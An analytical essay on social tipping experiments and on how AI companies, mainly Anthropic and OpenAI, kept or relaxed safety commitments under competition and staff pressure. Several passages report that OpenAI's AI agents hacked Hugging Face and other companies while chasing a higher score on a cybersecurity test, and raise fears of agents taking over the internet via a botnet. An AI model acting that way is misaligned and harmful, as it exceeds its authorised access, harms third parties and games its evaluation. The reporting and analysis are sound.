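The simulations in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* suggest that movement matters far more than network shape in tipping a convention. Committed people who never changed position had to make up about 25 percent of the population. If they sometimes swapped places with a neighbour, about a tenth as many were enough, because they kept reaching new neighbourhoods. AI researchers who change employers might spread a cheap safety practice in this way.

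Centola's confederates held their position because the researchers had told them to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, studied people's real opinions instead. They put 456 Chinese students in 16 networks and asked them about three contested issues, such as the cause of the US-China trade war. For each question, a program picked seven people in each network, about a quarter, whose views were unusual but similar to one another. In each of three rounds, everyone then saw five other people's answers and could revise their own.

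The minority generally drifted towards the majority. It drifted less when the researchers arranged for its members to see mostly each other's answers at first, and it then moved the majority slightly towards its own view. Without this arrangement it had almost no influence. Dissenting chapels may have helped abolitionists in the same way, by bringing together people whose views were unusual nationally. But even the connected minorities did not reverse their groups' opinions. When the researchers showed everyone mostly like-minded answers, the minority held its views more firmly but its influence on the majority faded, so a minority also needs contact with outsiders to influence them.

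Group identity can stop a new convention from spreading. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment run around the 2020 American election with groups made up entirely of Republicans or entirely of Democrats. Pairs of people earned money by pressing the same one of two buttons. Once a group had settled on a button, the researchers changed the payments for some randomly chosen members so that these members always earned more by pressing the other button.

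When the buttons carried the symbols @ and #, the change spread well beyond the people with the new payments, reaching 69 percent of the maximum possible spread on average. When they carried pictures of a triumphant Donald Trump or Joe Biden, there was no clear sign of any spread. Some people switched and others refused, so partners kept failing to match and lost money, even though nobody would have earned less if the whole group had switched. If Americans came to see caution about AI as a sign of belonging to one party, members of the other might reject even safety practices that cost them nothing.

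*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) repeated the naming game with groups of AI language models instead of people. Minorities could again overturn a convention, but the share they needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on the name the group already used. Groups of models favoured some names over others, and a minority promoting a favoured name needed far fewer members.

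### When the old practice pays more

The naming task gave people no lasting reason to prefer the old name. According to *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), partners gained 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch, whichever name they used. Someone who switched too early lost money for a while, but once the whole group had switched, the new name paid as well as the old one. The experiment therefore shows how a minority can change a habit, which is easier than overriding a commercial incentive.

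The researchers also simulated a version in which the old name pays twice as much as the new one. The simulated people multiply each name's pay by how often they have recently heard it, and choose the name with the higher result. Someone who remembers twelve encounters switches after hearing the new name in seven of them if both names pay the same, but only after hearing it in nine if the old name pays double.

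Centola and colleagues report that a minority can still win this game, and they write in their main article that a bias towards the old convention raises the required share only marginally. That may be true of a slight bias. But their rule implies that the minority needs about 42 percent of a large population when the old name pays double, and less than 10 percent when the new name does. The researchers did not test either case on people.

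In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, the economists Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler did give human participants unequal preferences. These shifted gradually, so participants had to weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the pressure to conform. But these participants had a private reason to want change, unlike a slave merchant, who had a private reason to resist it.

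*Contagion and escalation of rule violations* (Molleman, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) tested people who had to give up money to follow a rule. Just before the 2024 American election, 750 Republicans and Democrats watched a light move along a row of 100 squares. The rule was to click on the square that lit up most brightly, but squares further to the right paid more, and nobody enforced the rule. After choosing, participants saw an earlier participant's choice and could choose again.

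The researchers scored each choice from 0, for following the rule, to 1, for taking the best-paid square. First choices averaged 0.34. After people saw someone take the best-paid square, their scores rose by 0.15 on average, but after they saw someone follow the rule, their scores fell by only 0.01. The difference is not explained by scores having more room to rise than to fall, since people moved on average roughly 22 percent of the way towards the rule-breaker's choice and 4 percent of the way towards the rule-follower's.

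Molleman and colleagues found that rule-breakers from the participant's own party had more influence than those from the other party. They did not find the same effect for good examples, though they had expected to. This is discouraging for a company that hopes to lead by example, since its competitors may be more likely to copy a careless company that they see as similar to themselves.

Between 22 and 24 percent of participants consistently followed the rule, and a similar share consistently broke it. When the researchers added both groups to a simulation based on the experiment, rule-breaking settled at an intermediate level instead of taking over. The consistent rule-followers helped limit rule-breaking without converting everyone else. A real moral minority might do better, because this rule was arbitrary and breaking it hurt nobody. Participants also saw only one example at a time, so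 the experiment did not test a group that keeps up the pressure for years.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han put volunteers in charge of imaginary companies that were racing to develop a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people, who played in pairs. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Safe work moved a company forward by 1 step, while unsafe work moved it by 1.5 steps and also paid more each round.

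The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner that had worked unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had worked unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected players to work more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe work, but it did not. They added the 10 percent version later.

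The rules of the race may explain why even a high maximum risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round race against someone who always works safely, a single unsafe round wins the whole prize. At the 90 percent maximum, one unsafe round out of nine carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. A player who takes that chance can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout and sharing the prize.

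Fernández Domingos and Han then searched their data for other patterns. Because they had not predicted these, the results are more tentative:

- Players were more likely to work unsafely if their opponent had done so in the previous round. For a player who was level in the race and had just worked safely, the estimated effect would raise a 50 percent chance of unsafe work to about 65 percent.
- Players who were behind tended to work unsafely more often than players who were ahead. The estimate was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices.
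- Players who worked unsafely in the first round were more likely to do so later, although this link was also weaker in the most detailed analysis.

The researchers did not assign the opponents' moves at random, so they cannot be sure that one player's unsafe choice caused the other's. Still, retaliation makes sense in this race, because a player who falls half a step behind will lose the prize unless they catch up.

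The results suggest that a rival may match a safety-minded developer's safe first move, but is also likely to match an unsafe move. Good examples had little effect on Molleman's participants, but their choices did not affect each other's earnings. In a race, a company that holds back also gives its rival less reason to hurry, so restraint may spread more easily there.

Fernández Domingos and Han also ran a simulation in which players copy high earners, as in the earlier race models. When earnings strongly guided this copying, the most successful strategy depended on the maximum risk:

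| Maximum risk | Most successful strategy |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | Always work unsafely |
| 60% | Start unsafely, then copy the opponent's last move |
| 90% | Start safely, then copy the opponent's last move |

Staying safe whatever the opponent did, as the committed developers do in Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, was never the most successful strategy. The human experiment included no opponents instructed to always stay safe, so it does not show how often people would follow such an opponent's example and how often they would take the prize instead.

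The players also had little at stake beyond a payment for a short online task, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An AI company could lose billions of dollars of its investors' money, and an accident could harm people who had no part in the race. Larger stakes might make decision-makers more careful or tempt them to take more risks to win.

Each player could also change course alone from one round to the next. A chief executive who wants to match a rival's restraint may first have to persuade directors and investors, who can refuse. An executive who wants to speed up may meet resistance from employees committed to safety, a pressure no player in the experiment faced.

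## AI companies' safety commitments under competition

Anthropic is the best available evidence of what safety-focused people do when they run a leading AI company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was working on the dangers of AI in 2016, well before he and six others founded the company. They hoped to start what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would show that careful practices could succeed commercially and competitors would copy them to keep customers and recruits. In the mathematical race models, a developer that insists on safety usually falls behind. Anthropic has instead overtaken OpenAI in revenue, but along the way it gave up the promise that could have hurt its business most.

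### The pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop training or releasing models if its safety measures fall short. Anthropic made one in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy listed levels of capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards at each. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait. The company called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

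The commitment had an exception from the beginning, and Anthropic widened the exception before it dropped the commitment.

| Version | Date | When Anthropic would pause | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell short | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Whenever its safeguards fell short | A rival at or near the same capability level without equivalent safeguards |
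| 3.0 | February 2026 | Only if it had a clear lead, or if every leading rival had strong safeguards and its own were weaker | Built into the conditions |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | As in 3.0, but it might also choose to pause in other cases | Built into the conditions |

The early policy changed the company's behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which includes software filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to develop these filters and said that it had met the whole standard at reasonable cost. But Anthropic also narrowed the safeguards in May 2025. It decided that its security did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users.

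The next level was likely to be harder. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that it was becoming hard to be confident. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the pause commitment. Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its best models whether or not they crossed the threshold, so it did not stop examining that risk. The timing still supports the suspicion that Anthropic relaxed its rules as they began to constrain it.

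### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gives competition as the reason, arguing that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that careless rivals had not yet created this situation, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

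Anthropic also wrote that its capability levels had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. This uncertainty weakened the company's case for government action at a time when politicians cared more about competitiveness. Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

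Critics reply that a promise is worth little if the company drops it when keeping it becomes expensive. Competition was the main reason to want a pause commitment, since a company with no rivals could slow down without one. Williams and Freund also think an actual pause would have warned governments and the public more credibly than a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway. They worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

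Even so, Williams and Freund came to prefer the new version on balance. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the exception in version 2.0 would have let it continue. A company that left a promise to pause in its policy would have a reason to understate its models' danger, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive delay. This is a good argument for honesty in the policy, but it also implies that the earlier promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct the impression that the promise was binding.

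The two remaining promises to delay are hard to trigger. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it keeps a significant lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also delay to match its competitors' safeguards, but only if all those with comparable models are careful, so a single reckless competitor would free it from the promise. In the race model of Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, conditional agreements worked because developers could slow down a partner that cheated, but Anthropic cannot slow down OpenAI or Google.

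The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. Most of Anthropic's remaining plans for future safeguards are public goals rather than firm commitments. It has met some of these goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards almost three months early. Such goals can produce useful work, but the company chose ones it expected to achieve without slowing down.

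### Who can overrule whom

Without a firm pause commitment, Anthropic's restraint depends mostly on who controls the company. Its directors must weigh profit against its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026 divides power among five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights? |
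| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

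The founders' single Class F share outvotes all outside investors together, and the trustees choose most of the directors, so outside investors can buy a stake in Anthropic's profits but cannot take control of it. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the Trust, and that the Trust would run the company only after enough founders had left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, with no particular focus on AI safety.

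*Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports similar doubts. The Trust can formally delay or stop a model, but Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, points out that trustees have no authority over daily decisions. The law professor Ann Lipton says that the founders and the Trust hold the real power, so outsiders can only decide whether to trust them. The company's leaders can also rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes it a weak restraint on them. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

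Formal control may also fail in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board had formal control in 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but it had to reinstate him within days.

Under the voting rules, shareholders who dislike a safety measure cannot replace Anthropic's founders, so Tangermann's argument that a listed Anthropic will answer first to its shareholders is too simple. Shareholders can still sell, though, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money for the computing power that Anthropic has agreed to buy. Its leaders can therefore accept a loss, but they cannot ignore investors indefinitely.

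The filing warns investors of catastrophic risks, but Mowshowitz finds that it mentions human extinction only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary business risk, and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It also warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without AI that improves itself. An investor who relied on the filing would be better prepared for an AI accident than for a long voluntary pause.

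### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is good evidence that its leaders will accept some losses. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

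Courts have split over the dispute. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The company requested a rehearing in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

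Principle seems to have mattered in Anthropic's position, although the principle concerned weapons and civil liberties more than the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic was not refusing military business in general, and Tangermann reports that the Pentagon relied heavily on its technology during the war with Iran. Reputation may also explain part of the position, because a public stand against mass surveillance could appeal to customers and to the scarce researchers every laboratory wants to hire. But a company that cared only about its image could have looked for a vague compromise before the dispute reached the courts. Legal pressure cannot explain the position, because the government was punishing the company for it.

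The appeals court's reasoning could discourage other companies from setting similar limits. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, but a developer needs some of that ability to correct a dangerous model or stop people from misusing it. Anthropic's refusal also doesn't bind other companies, so the military can still look for a supplier that accepts its terms.

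### A model held back at OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The decision was costly because OpenAI was losing money every quarter and needed new products to attract customers and investors. But safety and profit conflicted little in this case. A business will not trust its files or payments to an AI system that lies or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix these faults. The next release also came soon, which limited the loss. Shelving a model that worked well for customers but posed a danger to everyone else would have tested OpenAI's commitment to safety more.

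In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Another such incident could have harmed the company far more than a late release.

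Government pressure may have mattered too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials had also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. So by September, OpenAI knew the government might intervene if it released a dangerous model. No public evidence shows that officials ordered OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but either fear of intervention or concern about safety would have led to the same decision.

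### Six weeks without pretraining

When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, critics said the listing would test its promise to put safety ahead of commercial success, as McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows users' intentions and human values, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay might last longer if progress was too slow.

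*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors may have seen the delay as good management, or as a sign that the company's research was advancing unusually fast. Rumours had spread over the weekend that its AI had found ways to defeat encryption, which the company did not confirm and some experts doubted. One morning's trading is not enough to distinguish between these explanations or to predict how investors would react to a year-long pause.

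Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. On LessWrong, one reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, which would mean Anthropic gave up little of its position in the race.

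The staff transfers are stronger evidence of sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work indefinitely. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Skilled researchers are among its scarcest resources, and the transfers will slow its other work well after January.

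No law required any of this, but Anthropic had reason to protect its reputation. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, helped launch *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of using its safety image to win over investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The word "quietly" is unfair to version 3.0, which Anthropic explained at length in public. More than 1,000 people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the statement, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #86*). Amodei says the company made its decision for safety reasons. The training delay began in November, around the time of the statement, so the criticism may have influenced the decision or only its announcement.

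### What each company would do alone

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should control the pace of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause development, and promised to help build the systems for doing so credibly. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. These positions were compatible, but OpenAI's required less of the company until governments acted.

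Events over the summer brought them closer. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said that companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare for new capabilities. In September Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which cites the breach and the growing ability of AI to build its successors as reasons to slow down. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

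1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to only the first step. The second needs government support, partly because some agreements between competitors to slow down could be illegal. Amodei's second essay, in November, added voluntary measures and proposals for legislation. The difference between the measures and the proposals suggests how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone.

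| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What it wants from everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Has begun working with them | A legal requirement |
| Wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | A trial of 14 days | Perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Slower development | One delay of at least six weeks | Limits on the pace of the whole frontier |

The 14-day trial is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Competition need not explain the whole difference, since a trial may sensibly start with a short period. But Amodei also thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and a six-week delay provides only a small part of that time.

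OpenAI has also shown more interest in slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts it among the companies that want to pace development. But OpenAI paused training after a breach, whereas Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

Many critics do not want AI companies to design the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he called for slowing it down. A shared limit on the pace of development could protect its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden many state laws, and doubts that passing it would be better than passing nothing. Joint limits could still be a good idea even though Anthropic has an interest in them, since a firm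 that sincerely wants to slow down also needs its rivals to join, but someone else should write the details.

### Higher standards or a faster race

The best evidence for Amodei's race to the top is the spread of written safety policies. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. Williams and Freund counted eleven companies with such policies by early 2026, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union drew on them for new laws. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. These companies might have acted without Anthropic's example, but the order of events fits Amodei's account.

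However, companies could copy these practices fairly cheaply. Adopting a policy that it can later revise costs a company much less than withholding a model from sale, and Anthropic said even its third level of safeguards had been affordable. When its pause commitment looked likely to become expensive, Anthropic abandoned it because rivals might not follow. In the experiment by Molleman and colleagues, people copied rule-breakers much more readily than rule-followers when following the rule cost them money. That result is consistent with Williams and Freund's worry that other companies might weaken their policies.

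A successful safety-focused company can also speed up the race. Amodei says that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over standards, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that some argue it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

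Roger Dearnaley, one of StanislavKrym's readers, defended Anthropic with illustrative numbers. Suppose rapid AI development has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic does it and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone then seems to make a good outcome less likely. But Anthropic might not finish first even if it stays in the race. If it has a one-in-three chance of doing so, its presence raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 percent to about 67 percent. If competition from Anthropic also makes every company hurry, and this lowers the chance by more than 7 percentage points, the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race, unless it made up the difference by improving its rivals' safety practices.

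Nobody can measure these quantities with any confidence, and Anthropic's leaders have strong reasons to estimate them generously. Every laboratory that considers itself more careful than the others can reason the same way, so several could keep racing for the sake of safety. Anthropic's six-week delay until January gives its competitors a chance to copy a practice that is more expensive than writing a policy, but they could also use the time to catch up.

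## Pressure from staff and boards inside AI companies

Anthropic's leaders chose to delay their next model. Employees can also demand restraint when their leaders have not chosen it, and directors can try to impose it. Since 2018, staff have forced a leading AI developer to reverse a major decision at least twice. Google's employees made the company give up a military contract, and OpenAI's employees overturned their board's attempt to remove the chief executive.

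### Why companies need their staff, and when they need them less

A data centre is worth little without people who know how to train and repair models. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports, citing DeepMind employees who support a union, that managers worry a great deal about losing researchers and have laid nobody off in years. Staff also know what a model did in tests before anyone outside the company does. A laboratory can replace one engineer, but if several hundred leave for a competitor in the same week, it may not be able to finish its next model.

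Several things weaken this power. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, so staff may lose money if the company withholds a product, though a researcher who has already sold some shares can afford to resign. Confidentiality terms stop people from describing the dangers they have seen. AI systems are also taking over some of the work. Axios reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its research and development in August, under human supervision. The DeepMind organisers want to unionise before managers can say that software could replace them. If they are right about the trend, a threat to walk out will be less effective each year.

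### Google and the Pentagon, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

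Google could have kept working on Maven and probably would have without the protest, so the protest did override a commercial incentive, though at little cost to Google. Press reports at the time valued the contract at about $9 million, with hopes of far more later. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. SpaceWar's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that on 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse a deal for classified military work. Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter eventually had about a thousand signatures,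 according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, but Google did not reverse its decision.

Nolan (2026) concludes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's staff now have limited leverage. Fewer employees signed in protest than in 2018, although Google's parent company had grown from about 85,000 employees early that year to more than 180,000 by 2026. The share who signed therefore fell from nearly 5 percent to well under 1 percent. Protest had also become riskier, since Google dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins over its work for Israel. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar military deals, so a refusal by Google would have left the business to competitors.

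Some employees had anticipated that last problem. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a joint letter accusing officials of playing the companies off against each other. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies still made deals, as knowing each other's views did not give staff control over their employers' decisions.

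### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity and no obligation to maximise investors' returns. Several were very worried about the dangers of AI. Helen Toner worked on AI policy at a research centre, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, co-led a team working on how to control AI more capable than people.

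The directors gave employees almost no explanation. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Investors pressed for Altman's return too. He was chief executive again within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Altman regained his board seat the following March, according to Silicon UK.

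The staff had a financial reason to sign. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the deal. But many also admired Altman, and the board gave them little reason to take its side because it would not explain itself. We can't tell from the signatures alone how much each of these motives mattered.

It is also unclear how much the dismissal had to do with safety. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. If so, the distrust was closely connected to safety, because a board with bad information cannot judge whether a model is dangerous.

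OpenAI's directors had the formal power to fire Sam Altman, but they still lost because the company's value lay largely in staff who were free to leave. Microsoft made the staff's threat to quit credible by promising jobs to everyone who did. Staff who quit to slow AI down would find it harder to get such an offer, since a company that wants to hire a whole laboratory usually wants it to keep building. Anthropic's trustees, who choose most of its board, could face the same difficulty if they overruled a popular chief executive.

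### Resignations and the right to warn

Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left in the following year. In April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on safety (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May (Fortune, 2024). Leike went to Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, left in October and warned that competition encourages "corner-cutting" on safety (quoted in Fortune).

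People who left could not always say why. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. The company dropped the threat after Vox reported it in May 2024.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter on the "right to warn". They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, support a culture of open criticism, set up anonymous channels for reporting danger, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously,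 according to The Hill.

Lawmakers have since granted part of this. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But the law's special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and it does not cover leaks to journalists.

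Resignations continued in autumn 2026, when David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He says he led the writing of the company's safety reports for major launches. In The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures are growing with the systems' abilities. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three other safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, with no reported link to Robinson's departure.

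A resignation is fairly good evidence of sincerity because the person gives something up. It is weaker evidence about the company's precautions, since colleagues who think them adequate rarely announce that they are staying. Resignations can also leave a company less cautious. Kokotajlo told Fortune that departures had decimated the ranks of OpenAI's researchers on the safety of human-level AI, and each departure removed someone who might have objected to the next release. Anthropic, OpenAI's strongest competitor, also grew out of such departures. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders, who started the company in 2021, had left OpenAI because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth ahead of safety.

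### A petition that executives signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

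The letter therefore shows agreement between many employees and their managers more than pressure from either side. It also asked for nothing that would immediately cost the companies money. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, accused the signers of playing down the danger. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less senior signers. He is probably right, but the abolitionists gained much of their influence by refusing to soften their main demand.

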